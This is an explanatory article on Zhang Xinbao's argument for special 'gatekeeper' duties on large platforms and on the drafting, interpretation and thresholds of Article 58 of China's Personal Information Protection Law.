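# Zhang Xinbao on gatekeeper duties for large internet platforms and Article 58 of China's Personal Information Protection Law

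## Zhang's 2021 proposal and the making of Article 58

Article 58 of China's Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL) places extra duties on the companies that run very large internet platforms. They must write data rules for the outside businesses that reach users through their platforms, stop serving those that seriously break the law, and accept supervision by a body made up mainly of outsiders. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress adopted the PIPL, *中华人民共和国个人信息保护法* (2021), on 20 August 2021, and it took effect on 1 November. Chinese scholars call the companies covered by Article 58 "gatekeepers", though the law does not use the word. Zhang Xinbao, a law professor at Renmin University of China in Beijing, was an early advocate of gatekeeper duties. He argued in 2021 that the largest platforms should have special duties to protect personal information because they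 control what other businesses on them can do with it.

Most of the PIPL applies to organisations of any size. The law defines personal information as any recorded information relating to an identified or identifiable person, excluding anonymised information. Processing covers everything from collection to deletion. The duties fall mainly on the "personal information processor", which is whoever independently decides why and how to process the information, roughly what EU law calls a "controller". A company that handles data only on someone else's instructions is an "entrusted party", and must keep the data secure and help the processor comply.

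Every processor needs the individual's consent or another legal ground, such as needing the data to perform a contract. It must also keep internal procedures, audit itself regularly, assess risky processing in advance and report leaks. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) coordinates enforcement and the writing of detailed rules. For serious violations, the authorities can fine a processor up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover, suspend its business, and bar the responsible managers from senior posts. Article 58 has no penalty of its own, so a gatekeeper that neglects its extra duties faces these general penalties.

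### Zhang's work before 2021

Before he turned to platforms, Zhang published a 2019 study of the personal information clause in the General Provisions of the Civil Law, which later became the opening book of China's Civil Code. Zhou Hanhua (2020) cites that study when recounting the clause's origin in *个人信息保护的法律定位*, an article on where personal information protection belongs in the legal system. The first draft of the General Provisions, in June 2016, had no clause on personal information. The legislature added one in November, after the death of Xu Yuyu, a student who had lost her tuition money to telephone fraud.

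At Renmin, Zhang also led a state-funded research project on internet security legislation. The project's output included a complete model statute, Zhang and Ge Xin's *Personal Information Protection Law (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2019), which they offered to legislators as a reference. Its 106 articles follow a formula of "strengthening two pillars, balancing three sides". The two pillars are stricter protection for sensitive information and freer use of ordinary information. The three sides are the interests of individuals, businesses and state bodies.

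The model statute divides those who process data into "information businesses" and government departments, with a chapter for each. None of its 106 article headings mentions platforms or separates large businesses from small ones. The closest provision to Article 58 is a general one on social responsibility, which requires every information business to accept supervision from government and society. Article 58 uses similar words in its duty to publish reports, but they are stock phrases of Chinese regulation, and Zhang and Ge applied them to businesses of every size. Nothing in the draft's design suggests that Zhang wanted a separate regime for the largest platforms in 2019.

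### The 2021 article

He made that case in "Research on Setting Special Personal Information Protection Duties for the 'Gatekeepers' of the Internet Ecosystem" (互联网生态"守门人"个人信息保护特别义务设置研究), in the third issue of the *Journal of Comparative Law* for 2021. Later scholars cite it regularly, including Yin Yuhan, a doctoral researcher at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, in a 2025 study of the gatekeeper's role, *个人信息守门人的角色定位与制度机理*.

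According to Yin, Zhang's argument began with the limits of enforcement. Many apps were breaking the data rules, and regulators could neither inspect them all nor keep up with new practices. A few companies, however, run services that every app has to pass through, and have the technical means to control what apps do there. Zhang's examples were app stores, mobile operating systems, and large apps that host "mini-programs", small programs from other businesses that run inside them. He argued that giving these companies a legal duty to act would cost less than leaving everything to the state, and would fit the regulation by proxy already common in Chinese internet law. To identify the companies, he used features such as economic scale, network effects and indispensability, drawing on the EU's proposals for large platforms.

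The European model was very new. The European Commission had proposed the Digital Markets Act (DMA), a competition law for companies it also called gatekeepers, on 15 December 2020, according to Han Tianzhu and Zhuo Ao's 2024 study of the act's effect on personal data, *欧盟«数字市场法»对个人数据保护的影响*. Zhang borrowed the term but wanted gatekeepers to use their position to stop other companies' violations, whereas the DMA restrains them from using it against competitors and customers.

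### What Article 58 requires

Article 58 applies to a personal information processor that provides "important internet platform services", has a very large number of users, and runs complex types of business. The law sets no numerical thresholds for these criteria. The article lists the duties in four numbered items, the first of which contains two separate tasks.

1. The company must build a compliance system for personal information protection, following state regulations. It must also set up an independent body, composed mainly of outside members, to supervise how it protects personal information.
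2. It must write platform rules that state how the providers of products and services on the platform may process personal information and what they must do to protect it. In writing them it has to observe the principles of openness, fairness and impartiality.
3. It must stop serving any provider on the platform that seriously violates laws or administrative regulations in processing personal information.
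4. It must regularly publish a social responsibility report on personal information protection and accept supervision by society.

The platform rules and the service cut-off concern other businesses' conduct. The compliance system, the outside body and the report appear to concern the company itself, but scholars disagree over whether they too are mainly meant to make its policing of other businesses effective. The order in which the legislature added these requirements is relevant to that disagreement.

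### From no clause to four items

Drafting began in 2018. The Standing Committee's Legislative Affairs Commission worked with the Communist Party's central cyberspace office, which is the CAC under another name. They commissioned expert groups to study particular topics and consulted ministries, companies and scholars. On 13 October 2020 Liu Junchen, a deputy director of the commission, presented a first draft of seventy articles. According to the Standing Committee's gazette, he described an internet of 900 million users and more than three million apps, and outlined the internal procedures, audits, risk assessments and notice of leaks required of processors in general. He did not mention large platforms, and the draft gave them no special duties.

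The clause first appeared in the bill at its second reading, in April 2021. Jiang Bixin, a vice-chair of the congress's Constitution and Law Committee, reported that "some departments and experts" had suggested strengthening the duties of super-large platforms and the related supervision. The committee, which revises bills between readings, proposed a new article, then numbered 57. It would require these platforms to set up the outside body, stop serving serious violators, and publish regular reports. The text is in *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China (Draft)* (2021), a translation by DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy.

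Duan Zhichao, Cai Kemeng and colleagues at the Chinese law firm Han Kun discussed the new article in *千呼万唤始出来* (2021), a client note on the second draft. They described the cut-off duty as a "gatekeeper" responsibility for the products and services on a platform, and saw the outside supervision as a way to raise the platform's own standard of compliance. They also thought the clause could be seen as a data regulator's contribution to the antitrust campaign then under way against Chinese platforms.

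Two additions followed in August. On the 17th Jiang told the Standing Committee that departments and experts wanted large internet companies to treat the businesses on their platforms fairly and reasonably when writing rules on personal information. The committee therefore added the duty to make platform rules, together with the three principles. In the legislature's papers, then, this duty began as a way to protect businesses from the platform, although the platform can obviously also use the rules to discipline them. In the same item of the report, the committee responded to another concern about unequal size by authorising the CAC to write separate rules for small processors.

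The compliance system requirement was the last addition, and it took two days. Standing Committee members discussed the third draft in groups on the afternoon of 17 August, and some asked that large platforms build compliance systems and tighten their internal management. The Constitution and Law Committee met that evening to review the members' comments. It reported on 19 August with the requirement added, and the Standing Committee passed the law the next day.

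Some of the April wording also changed, and the published reports contain no explanation. The description of the platform services changed from "basic" to "important". "Basic" suggests infrastructure that other businesses build on, which is close to Zhang's picture of points that every app must pass. "Important" is vaguer and could cover more services. The outside body's task changed from supervising "personal information processing activities" to supervising the state of "personal information protection".

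Yin concludes from this history that the April text gave platforms only one role, that of an auxiliary regulator, and that the August additions equip them for it. On this reading, platform rules let a company write penalties into its agreements with businesses, and a compliance system organises the work. This makes the article coherent, but the legislature's papers only partly support it. Jiang's April report paired heavier duties with more supervision, his first August report dealt with fairness to businesses, and the members who asked for compliance systems were talking about the platforms' internal management. The drafters seem to have worried about the platforms' own conduct too.

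### Did Zhang shape the clause?

Zhang published his paper while the legislature was still working on the law, and he drew on the EU's proposals. Both points are documented, but his influence on Article 58 is only presumed. The presumption is easy to make because his paper's title describes almost exactly what Article 58 does.

The printed article probably came too late to prompt the original three duties. The *Journal of Comparative Law* appears every two months, so its third issue would have come out in about May. The Constitution and Law Committee went through the bill on 1 and 20 April, and DigiChina posted its translation of the second draft, which included the clause, on 29 April. (The gazette dates Jiang's report 16 April, which must be a mistake, because the report describes the meeting of the 20th.) Zhang may still have shown people a manuscript or advised the drafters in person,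 as Chinese law professors often do. The legislature's published papers neither confirm this nor rule it out.

Yin's description of the article even suggests the reverse order. Yin says Article 58's test for coverage closely resembles the EU's gatekeeper regime, and adds in a footnote that Zhang had noticed this while the PIPL was still in draft. Taken literally, that would mean Zhang was commenting on a clause he had already seen. But the footnote is short, and Yin may mean only that Zhang was writing about the EU proposals at the time.

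Zhang's article could more easily have influenced the August changes, since it was probably in print by then. In its papers, the legislature identifies the sources of the suggestions it adopted only by category. Departments and experts asked for the April clause and later for fair platform rules, and members of the Standing Committee asked for the compliance system. Zhang could have been one of the experts on either occasion, but so could many others.

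Two other people have better-documented connections to the clause. DigiChina's commentary on the second draft, *China's Draft Privacy Law Adds Platform Self-Governance, Solidifies CAC's Role*, describes Zhou Hanhua of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences as "an influential figure in developing the PIPL". He reportedly favoured the outside body as a way to scrutinise companies whose algorithms and practices were opaque. Yang Heqing, then deputy head of the economic law office in the Legislative Affairs Commission, told an academic conference in 2019 that he favoured private parties regulating themselves as part of a shared system of data protection. Yin treats these remarks as the earliest public statement of the thinking behind Article 58. Yang made them about two years before Zhang's article, and his office drafted the law. However, Yang's remarks expressed general support for self-regulation,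 not the clause's three specific duties, and Zhou's support for the outside body does not show that he proposed it.

The drafters could also have drawn the idea from foreign and domestic models, without any single scholar supplying it. The DMA proposal came out between the first and second drafts, and DigiChina's analysts saw similarities between the new duties and both the proposal and its companion, the Digital Services Act. Yang later acknowledged the resemblance in his commentary on the finished law, but maintained that heavier duties for the largest platforms in data protection specifically were a Chinese invention. Within China, statutes on cybersecurity and food safety already required platforms to act against serious violations by their users. Draft rules on mobile apps from the same spring gave duties to app stores and phone makers, and Duan and colleagues cited them as an instance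 of the same approach.

Zhang's influence on how people read Article 58 is much easier to trace. Yin uses Zhang's three control points to explain which platform services count as "important", and cites a second article by Zhang, from 2022, on the independent body the new law required.

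## How platforms are made to police other businesses' use of data

### Zhang's case for enlisting platforms

Zhang started from the premise that regulators could not check every app, and figures on direct enforcement support him. The Chinese law firm Global Law Office (2022) noted in its newsletter *数据合规时事速递* that the CAC had dealt with 135 apps in one campaign. Other agencies run campaigns too, but the market held more than three million apps.

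Many violations are also hard to see from outside. In a note on public-interest lawsuits, lawyers at Han Kun (2021) described how apps use their terms of service to obtain broad permissions. When data leaks, the user often cannot tell which company was responsible. Proving a case takes technical evidence, and one person's loss is usually small, so few people sue.

Platforms have better tools at each of Zhang's three control points. An app store can check an app's privacy terms before listing it. A phone's operating system controls which apps can access the camera or contacts, and a large app such as Alipay can monitor the mini-programs inside it. Yin, following Zhang, values these positions because a company at any of them can supervise many others. The idea also appears outside China. Van Hoboken and Ó Fathaigh (2021) observed in *Smartphone platforms as privacy regulators* that app stores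 already govern how apps behave.

Zhang claims that a legal duty on platforms would be cheaper than direct enforcement, but Yin's account includes no figures to support this, and much of the state's saving would be a cost to the platforms. The claim is most plausible where a platform already runs the necessary checks for its own reasons, as app stores do when they review new apps, and less plausible where the platform would have to build a new surveillance system.

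### Regulation through agents

Zhang described China's usual approach to governing the internet as regulation "by agent" (代理式监管), in which the state designates a private company to stop violations that officials would otherwise have to stop themselves. The approach was first used in censorship. Jufang Wang, in *Platform Responsibility with Chinese Characteristics*, traces it to a 2000 regulation that required internet services to watch for illegal content and remove it at once. Xi Jinping said in 2016 that internet companies should take "primary responsibility" for online information, and Wang finds the phrase in every relevant regulation since 2017.

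Regulators already use app stores in this way for personal data. In a notice (2026), Apple told a developer that the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology had found that the developer's app broke the rules on personal information. If the developer did not fix it by 20 April 2026, the ministry would demand that Apple remove the app from its Chinese store. Officials had identified the violation, and Apple only had to carry out the sanction. Article 58 requires more of gatekeepers, because they must stop serving serious violators even without an official order.

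### Kraakman's conditions

Yin connects Zhang's reasoning to a theory that the American legal scholar Reinier Kraakman published in 1986. Kraakman was interested in third-party enforcement, in which the law makes a private company prevent violations by others who depend on its services. His gatekeepers were intermediaries such as law firms and securities dealers, who can block a fraudulent deal by refusing to work on it. In Yin's summary, a legal duty of this kind makes sense under four conditions:

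- Serious violations are occurring.
- The gatekeeper is able and willing to prevent them.
- Private incentives alone do not lead it to do enough.
- The law can bring about prevention at a reasonable cost.

The app market, as Zhang Xinbao describes it, easily meets the first condition, and the control points he identifies show that platforms are able to act. Whether they are willing to is less certain. A law firm gains little from its client's fraud, but a platform may earn fees or advertising revenue from the businesses it polices, and it also processes personal information on a huge scale itself. Zhang Weiyi (2024) argues in *网络平台"守门人"制度研究* that the largest platforms' exploitation of data has undermined the neutrality that the traditional theory assumed.

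The evidence is mixed on whether platforms have their own incentives to police other businesses' use of data. According to Yin, Alipay, Xiaomi's app store and Tencent's open platform had all adopted rules stricter than the law before the PIPL took effect, so some platforms had their own reasons to act. But Liu Quan (2020), in *网络平台的公共性及其实现*, a study of e-commerce platforms' public role, warned that platforms overlook violations when doing so is profitable in the short term. A legal duty would matter most for platforms with that incentive.

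Article 58 also differs from Kraakman's model in how it motivates the gatekeeper. Kraakman relies on vicarious liability, which holds the gatekeeper responsible for another party's wrong. The Chinese legislature instead gave platforms explicit duties under public law and expects them to build compliance systems to fulfill those duties. Yin sees this as a newer form of gatekeeping, suited to companies that are themselves major targets of regulation.

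### Writing the platform's rules

In practice, the duty to write platform rules comes first, because businesses need to know what the platform forbids. Article 58 requires the rules to cover two broad subjects, processing and protection, but lists no required clauses.

Draft rules for mobile apps from April 2021 give a better idea of the possible content. In their note on the draft, *简评《移动互联网应用程序个人信息保护暂行规定》*, Duan and colleagues explained that app stores would have to review apps before listing them, tell users what data each app collects, and handle complaints. Phone makers would have to record when apps used sensitive permissions and show users the record. The draft's definition of a distribution platform could also cover the mini-program services of WeChat, Baidu and Alipay. The government had still not finalised the draft when Yin wrote in 2025. In January 2026 the CAC published a new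 draft on apps' use of personal information. According to Conventus Law (2026), it also applies to mini-programs, distribution platforms and smart devices.

The three principles limit how a platform uses its rule-making power. Yin takes their meanings from a commentary edited by Long Weiqiu. Openness means publishing the rules where anyone can consult them. Fairness means writing them to treat businesses alike, and impartiality means applying them neutrally. A platform would violate fairness and impartiality if, for example, it banned outside mini-programs from collecting location data for advertising but ignored the same practice in a mini-program run by its own subsidiary.

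As Liu explains, the E-Commerce Law already applied these three principles to platforms' trading rules, and also requires platforms to seek public comment before changing those rules. Article 58 includes the principles but not the consultation requirement. Yin proposes that regulators approve a gatekeeper's rules and any major revision. Draft data security regulations of November 2021, which DigiChina translated, contained a similar review requirement, but the government dropped it from the final version.

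### Stopping service

Article 58 does not define a "serious" violation, and a gatekeeper has to judge whether another business's conduct qualifies. A business that breaks the platform's rules but not the law does not trigger the statutory duty, though the platform may be entitled to act under its contract.

Yin wants regulators to set measurable thresholds and suggests two approaches. In the first, based on the public interest, regulators would consider how much information the business processed, how sensitive it was, what the business did with it and what resulted. In the second, borrowed from tort law, they would consider whether the business acted maliciously, what loss a person suffered, and whether the processing caused it. A leak of one person's medical file, for example, may be serious under the second approach but minor under the first.

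Drawing on the Tsinghua law professor Cheng Xiao, Yin reads "stopping service" as also covering several measures: deleting or blocking content, disconnecting links, forbidding downloads and removing an app. Yin would match each kind of violation to a measure, both to guide platforms and to keep sanctions proportionate. This reading is sensible but stretches the text a little, because Article 58 requires the platform to stop serving the provider, which could mean ending the whole relationship.

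The April 2021 draft shows what a more detailed procedure might look like. Duan and colleagues set out its steps:

1. The regulator gives the app five working days to correct a violation.
2. If the app fails to do so, the regulator can name it publicly.
3. After another five working days, the regulator can have app stores remove it.
4. If the violation continues, network providers can cut its connection.

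A removed app could not return to any store for 40 working days. Article 58 sets no timetable or correction period, and it has no procedure for reinstatement.

### A mini-program that resells user data

Suppose a discount-coupon mini-program inside Alipay collects users' phone numbers and sells them to a marketing company without their consent. Alipay's published rules on mini-program violations already cover this. According to Yin, who cites a practitioner's guide by Wang Lei, the rules have separate provisions on data security and on privacy and authorisation. They forbid maliciously reselling users' personal information, collecting unnecessary data, tricking users into entering data and improperly gathering face data. Depending on the circumstances, Alipay can issue a warning, withdraw a version of the mini-program, hide it, take it offline, or end the operator's mini-program business.

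Alipay was therefore already doing most of what the rule-writing duty requires. The duty makes such rules compulsory and subjects them to the three principles, so Alipay has to publish the ban and apply it equally to small shops and major business partners.

Detecting the resale is harder. Alipay can see which data the mini-program requests through Alipay's systems, but the operator may sell the data from its own servers. Zhang's premise that platforms have the technical means to control other businesses is much stronger for how those businesses collect data than for what they do with it afterwards. Alipay might learn of the resale from complaints, a regulator or the press.

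Once Alipay has evidence, it has to decide how serious the violation is. If the operator sold thousands of phone numbers for profit, Yin's public-interest factors point towards a serious violation, and Alipay must stop serving the operator. A warning would not be enough, even though Alipay's own rules include warnings. If the mini-program had requested phone numbers it did not need but sold none, Alipay could reasonably withdraw that version and ask for a correction. Neither sanction recovers data that has already left the platform.

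### Do the duties reach the platform's own conduct?

The example concerns a violation by another business. The scholars disagree about whether Article 58's provisions on the compliance system, the outside body and the public report also impose stricter duties on a gatekeeper's own use of personal information.

Yao Zhiwei reads all of the duties in Article 58 as duties to supervise others. As Yin reports his argument, this reading keeps the article consistent and avoids an imbalance between companies of similar size. A bank or an airline may process as much personal information as a platform does, so it would be odd to give only the platform stricter rules for its own processing. Yin agrees, arguing from the rest of the statute. Other articles already give individuals a right to transfer their data, let companies share data with consent, and scale compliance to risk, so reading further duties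 on these subjects into Article 58 would duplicate or contradict those articles.

Zhou Hanhua, Cheng Xiao and Xie Zhengshan also find direct duties for platforms in Article 58. Zhou would use it to make gatekeepers honour the right to data transfer sooner and to stop them combining personal information across their businesses. He thinks a clause that leaves out platforms' own abuse of data does only half of what a gatekeeper clause should. Cheng would subject platforms' development of facial recognition and AI to outside ethical supervision. Xie argues for a higher duty of care towards the systemic risks that come with a platform's size.

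Yin mainly objects that this second camp has imported the aims of EU competition law into a data protection statute. That is a fair criticism of some proposals, especially those that treat market dominance as the problem. But it does not apply to Cheng, who by Yin's own account considers the DMA fundamentally different from Article 58 in whom it covers, its purpose and its requirements. One can think that a company with hundreds of millions of users should protect their data especially well without holding any view about its market power.

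Zhang's position is less clear than either camp's. The parts of his 2021 article that Yin cites are about policing other businesses, and Yin appears to count him with Yao. But Zhang was writing before the legislature had settled the text, and he could argue for this duty without rejecting others. Yin also cites Zhang's 2022 article to support a general remark about how to define large platforms, and that remark mentions harm that platforms themselves do to consumers. None of this shows that Zhang limited gatekeepers' duties to supervising others.

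The CAC has since moved towards direct duties. In August 2026 it published draft rules for "large personal information processors", which Caixin's *China Proposes Independent Privacy Oversight Committees for Big Tech* (2026) described as a further step in implementing the gatekeeper provision. Reed Smith's *China proposes enhanced data protection rules for large-scale personal information handlers* (2026) summarises requirements for itemised privacy policies, internal procedures, data storage in China and answers to complaints within 15 working days. These requirements cover the company's own processing, and the summary includes no duty to police businesses on a platform. The draft also covers large companies that do not run platforms, so it largely avoids the imbalance that worried Yao. It does not settle what Article 58 means, but it makes the narrow reading less important in practice.

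### Abuse of the power to police

A company that writes rules, detects violations and imposes sanctions has a good deal of power over the businesses that depend on it. Liu compares this to one body holding legislative, executive and judicial power. Taobao, Alibaba's online marketplace, could impose more than ten kinds of sanction on merchants, from warnings and lower search rankings to closing a shop or freezing an account. Merchants could in theory leave, but they would lose the reputation and customers they had built there.

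Courts have offered limited help to businesses and users who challenge platforms' decisions. When Tmall, another Alibaba marketplace, declined to renew a merchant's contract in 2018, the court treated the renewal standards as Tmall's to set and would not assess whether they were reasonable. In another case, a player complained that the game company NetEase had permanently closed his account without warning. The court upheld the ban because the parties had not agreed on prior notice. Courts could defer to a platform in the same way if it cut off a mini-program operator by mistake.

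Platforms' sanctions can also cause serious conflict. *互联网平台处罚权的法律规制* (2025), an article on platforms' power to punish, cites a 2024 news report that around a hundred merchants had surrounded a building of the shopping platform Temu to protest heavy fines. Policing may also create new privacy risks. Li Lin, in *超级平台犯罪治理权的基本构造与行使规则*, a study of platforms' role in controlling crime, warns of excessive monitoring, needless profiling of users and transfers of data for the platform's own benefit. A gatekeeper that inspects other companies' data use could gain access to more of their data.

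Liu would let platforms keep regulating, but with safeguards borrowed from administrative law. Before imposing a sanction, a platform should tell the business, give reasons and hear its reply. It should try a mild measure before a severe one, treat businesses equally, and compensate those who reasonably relied on rules it has changed. Courts should review both the procedure and the substance. Ma Hui (2025), in *公共性视角下平台协议的法律规制研究*, similarly favours open and participatory rule-making, with requirements to exclude bias and hear the other side. *平台规则效力判定标准的重构* (2024) goes further and would treat platform rules as void if they are disproportionate or discriminatory.

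The government has adopted part of this programme for online shopping. Its measures on the supervision of trading platforms' rules, translated by Japan's trade promotion agency (JETRO, 2026), took effect on 1 February 2026. They regulate how these platforms write, change and enforce their rules. Many gatekeepers run marketplaces and so are covered, but an operating system or app store may not be.

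The safeguards are hard to reconcile with the duty to stop service. If a gatekeeper takes too long over notice and a hearing, a serious violator keeps processing data. A gatekeeper may also fear a regulator's fine more than a small business's complaint, and so cut off businesses even when the violation is doubtful. Clear thresholds for seriousness would reduce this problem, as would a provision allowing temporary suspension while the business responds.

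### Liability and penalties

If Alipay failed to act against the coupon mini-program, a user whose number was sold might want compensation from Alipay as well as the operator. Yin argues that Article 58 should not create extra civil or criminal liability, so the user would have to rely on the Civil Code's ordinary tort rules. Wang explains, in the context of online content, that a platform avoids liability for damages under those rules if it promptly takes the necessary measures after an injured user notifies it. Regulators can therefore hold a Chinese platform strictly responsible even when it does not owe users damages.

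Liu, writing before the PIPL, thought notice-based rules too lenient because a platform can pretend not to know about a violation, and the harm may be done by the time a user complains. He favoured a higher duty of care, and thought a gatekeeper with a monopoly should sometimes pay for others' violations even if it could not control them, because it had profited from them. This is closer to Kraakman's model. It would give platforms a strong reason to look for hidden resale, but it could also make them more eager to remove businesses on thin evidence. Cheng devoted a 2023 article to platforms' civil liability for breaching gatekeeper duties, so the question remains open among PIPL specialists.

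It is also unclear whether administrative penalties apply to a platform that merely overlooks another company's resale of personal information. Article 66, which contains the law's general fines, covers those who process personal information unlawfully or without meeting the law's protection duties, and such a platform is not obviously doing either. Yin argues that Article 58 is one of the law's processing duties, so Article 66 applies when a gatekeeper neglects its role, hides the facts or lets large-scale risks spread.

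Yin would use fines sparingly because the duties are open-ended, the state has in effect outsourced part of its own work, and heavy punishment could discourage platforms from doing more than the minimum. Yin would have regulators first summon the company for a formal talk under Article 64, then fine it if that fails. The CAC's drafts still allow heavier measures. *Platforms face stringent new privacy rules* (Zhao, 2025) reported that a November 2025 draft for large platforms threatened severe penalties for repeated or massive data incidents. According to Reed Smith, the August 2026 draft provides for inspections, formal talks and correction orders, and leaves liability to existing laws, including the PIPL. If a company does not correct its violations, regulators could also make it hand its processing of personal information to an approved outside data centre.

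## Which companies count as gatekeepers, and whether AI companies do

Article 58 imposes extra duties only on a company that provides an important internet platform service, has a very large number of users and runs complex types of business. The statute defines none of these terms. Yin considers Article 58 one of the few PIPL articles that have had little practical effect, and blames its abstract wording.

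### Important platform services

Zhang's control points offer one way to decide which services are "important". Yin would limit the word to control points of this kind and cites Zhang's three as examples: app stores, mobile operating systems and apps that host mini-programs.

App stores, operating systems and apps that host mini-programs each lack information that another has. An app store has a record of what a developer promises, while the operating system can detect which data the app actually requests. Neither can easily monitor a mini-program, because it runs inside another app and uses that app's permissions. Only the host app can distinguish one mini-program's requests from another's.

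Yin also wants few enough gatekeepers for regulators to coordinate them, which means leaving out some companies in useful positions. Duan and colleagues explained that the April 2021 draft rules on apps also gave duties to third-party service providers and companies that provide network access. Many apps embed code from the same outside supplier, for example to handle advertising, so that supplier is arguably a control point too. Yin presents Zhang's three as examples, so others may also count.

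Some very large companies do not fit the gatekeeper idea. The ride-hailing company DiDi holds a great deal of personal information, but it is not an obvious control point, since its drivers do not run their own apps inside its service. In 2022 the CAC fined DiDi 8.026 billion yuan, and its chairman and its president 1 million yuan each. *Law and Practice of Personal Data Protection in the Digital World* (Charles Chao Wang, 2025) describes this as the CAC's heaviest penalty to date. The case shows that regulators can punish a large company's own violations without first calling it a gatekeeper.

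### Very many users

Laws don't usually limit the duty to police others to large companies. Yin points out that China's laws on cybersecurity, food safety and medicines require platforms of any size to act against serious violations. Data protection laws elsewhere also rarely vary duties by company size. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation applies the same rules to all processing, and American state laws mostly use size only to decide whether a company is covered.

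Yin nevertheless thinks a size condition makes sense in Article 58. A platform with very many users is likely to have many businesses handling their data, so violations there can spread widely. Regulators can guide a few supervising platforms more easily than hundreds, and smaller companies avoid a heavy burden. A single misuse of data also usually does little measurable harm, so it is hard to justify making every platform a supervisor.

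Yin prefers to count active users rather than registered ones, since people abandon accounts. But the usual count of active users includes everyone who opens an app, even those who hardly use it. It also leaves out businesses that collect large amounts of user data through a platform's programming interfaces. Yin would adjust the count of individuals for how often and how long they use the service, and the count of businesses for how often they call the interfaces and how much data they collect. Regulators would settle the formula with the industry and update the threshold as the market grows.

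This would measure a platform's supervisory reach better than a simple headcount, but it would be less certain. A company can look up its monthly active users, whereas a weighted figure would depend on a formula the company might dispute.

### Complex types of business

Yin doubts that this criterion is needed, because a company's position and number of users are enough to identify a gatekeeper. The legislature's reasons for including it are unknown. Yin guesses that regulators find some businesses too complex to supervise from outside, and so want the platform to supervise them.

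As a practical test, Yin suggests asking whether the company runs several kinds of business, and whether it both hosts other companies and competes with them. A company that runs a payment service, a shop and a video app can combine what it learns about a person from all three. If it also hosts outside shops, it might use its authority over their data to favour its own shop. Citing Yao Zhiwei, Yin would treat complexity as a secondary criterion and give it less weight when it conflicts with the other two.

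That is hard to reconcile with the text of Article 58, which lists the three features together with nothing to suggest that one matters less. A single-purpose app store with 300 million users would be an ideal supervisor in Zhang's sense, but on an ordinary reading the article might not cover it because its business is simple.

### Zhang's economic markers

Besides the control points, three economic markers are linked to Zhang's 2021 article: scale, network effects (a service becomes more useful as more people join) and indispensability. Yin cites Zhang and Yao together for the whole set, so Zhang may not have used every marker himself.

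Yin traces the markers to the Digital Markets Act, whose tests are much more precise than Article 58's. Geopolitechs' *China drafts rule requiring big tech to store personal data* lists them in a comparison with China's rules. A company needs an annual EU turnover of €7.5 billion or a market value of €75 billion. It must provide a service on a fixed list, such as a search engine, social network or operating system, and reach at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users in the EU. It must also have met these conditions for three years.

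Zhang seems to have moved towards identifying gatekeepers by user numbers in his 2022 article on independent oversight bodies. Yin cites the article for the point that economic size suits a law about market dominance, while user numbers matter more when a law targets violations by businesses on a platform or harm that the platform does to consumers. Yin's example is the EU's Digital Services Act, which identifies very large platforms by their number of users alone. But Yin does not quote Zhang on this or report that he gave up the earlier markers, so Zhang may only have changed the emphasis.

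### Supervisor or monopolist?

Yin objects that the European markers identify the wrong kind of company. The DMA regulates companies that control a bottleneck between businesses and customers, because they can use it to distort the market. Turnover and market value help regulators find such companies without a full antitrust investigation. Yin reads Article 58 as aimed at companies that can stop other people's violations, and a high market value isn't evidence that a company can do this.

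The markers can also affect what people expect of a gatekeeper. Yin argues that if regulators choose companies for their market power, it becomes natural to read Article 58 as a remedy for it. China already has an antitrust law, which requires officials to define a market and assess the harm to competition before they act. Chinese lawyers still disagree about whether to add DMA-style rules that skip those steps. Yin thinks it would be wrong to introduce such rules indirectly through a data protection statute.

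The objection is strong against market value but weaker against indispensability. Kraakman's gatekeepers can stop wrongdoing because the wrongdoer needs their service. If an app can reach its users just as easily through another store, removal from one store achieves little. Network effects are also relevant because they make it hard for a business to move elsewhere. A company can be indispensable in this sense without any finding that it has abused a dominant position.

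Scholars who want Article 58 to cover more than supervision can also reply that power over data is different from market power. Yin discusses Orla Lynskey, a data protection scholar who called very large platforms "digital gatekeepers" because they control both access to information and the processing of personal data. Lynskey argued that traditional antitrust methods do not address the non-economic harm this control can cause, and later preferred the term "data power". Xie Zhengshan uses the same idea to argue for direct duties on Chinese gatekeepers, with antitrust law as a supplement. On this view, a platform that can track a person's shopping, payments and messages needs special rules even if it has strong competitors.

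Article 58's wording gives this reply some support. It selects companies by size and complexity, criteria that also fit companies whose own use of data is risky. Yin's account of complexity includes the danger that a platform will combine data across its businesses or abuse its authority over others. If the legislature had wanted only to make platforms supervise others, it could have placed the duty on every app store and operating system, as other Chinese laws do with platforms in their fields.

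Yin answers that Lynskey mostly describes a kind of power and says less about how the law should restrain it. That is a fair criticism of the theory, but Zhou Hanhua makes more specific proposals on transferring and combining data. He would also sort platforms by whether they control a key channel, then rank them by number of users and market value. The data-power camp therefore has a good case for special duties on large companies, though using market value to select them is still hard to justify in a privacy law.

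### The official thresholds

Chinese regulators have used both economic and user-based tests. In October 2021 the State Administration for Market Regulation, the country's competition and consumer regulator, published draft guidelines that graded platforms by size. To be in the top grade, "super platforms", a platform needed 500 million annual active users in China and a market value of 1 trillion yuan. For the grade below, it needed 50 million users and 100 billion yuan. The criteria for both grades also included a platform's ability to restrict merchants' access to users, which is similar to the DMA's focus on bottlenecks. Yin does not think the guidelines settle who is a gatekeeper under Article 58, because they apply one definition to many regulatory aims.

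The Network Data Security Management Regulations, in force since 1 January 2025, dropped market value as a criterion. They define a "large network platform" by its number of users, the complexity of its business and the effect of its data processing on the country. According to Geopolitechs' translation, the CAC's November 2025 draft on large platforms kept the same user thresholds but loosened the business test. Either important services or several types of business would meet it, whereas Article 58 lists both.

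On 7 August 2026 the CAC published a new draft that merged the November text with an earlier one on outside supervisory committees, which Caixin covered in *External Supervision Looms Over China's Big Tech* (2025). The August draft applies to "large personal information processors", and a company can meet its tests without running a platform.

| Text | Status | Minimum size | Other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
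| Draft platform guidelines, October 2021 (top grade) | Draft | 500 million annual active users | Core business in at least two types of platform service; market value of 1 trillion yuan; very strong ability to restrict merchants' access to users |
| Network Data Security Management Regulations | In force since January 2025 | 50 million registered users or 10 million monthly active users | Complex business types; data processing with an important effect on national security, the economy or people's livelihoods |
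| CAC draft on large platforms, November 2025 | Merged into the August 2026 draft | 50 million registered users or 10 million monthly active users | Important network services or several types of service; serious national consequences if data leaks or suffers damage; other circumstances that regulators specify |
| CAC draft on large personal information processors, August 2026 | Draft | Personal information of 10 million people | Important network service or several lines of business, involving personal information; processing with an important effect on national security, the economy, social stability, or public health and safety |

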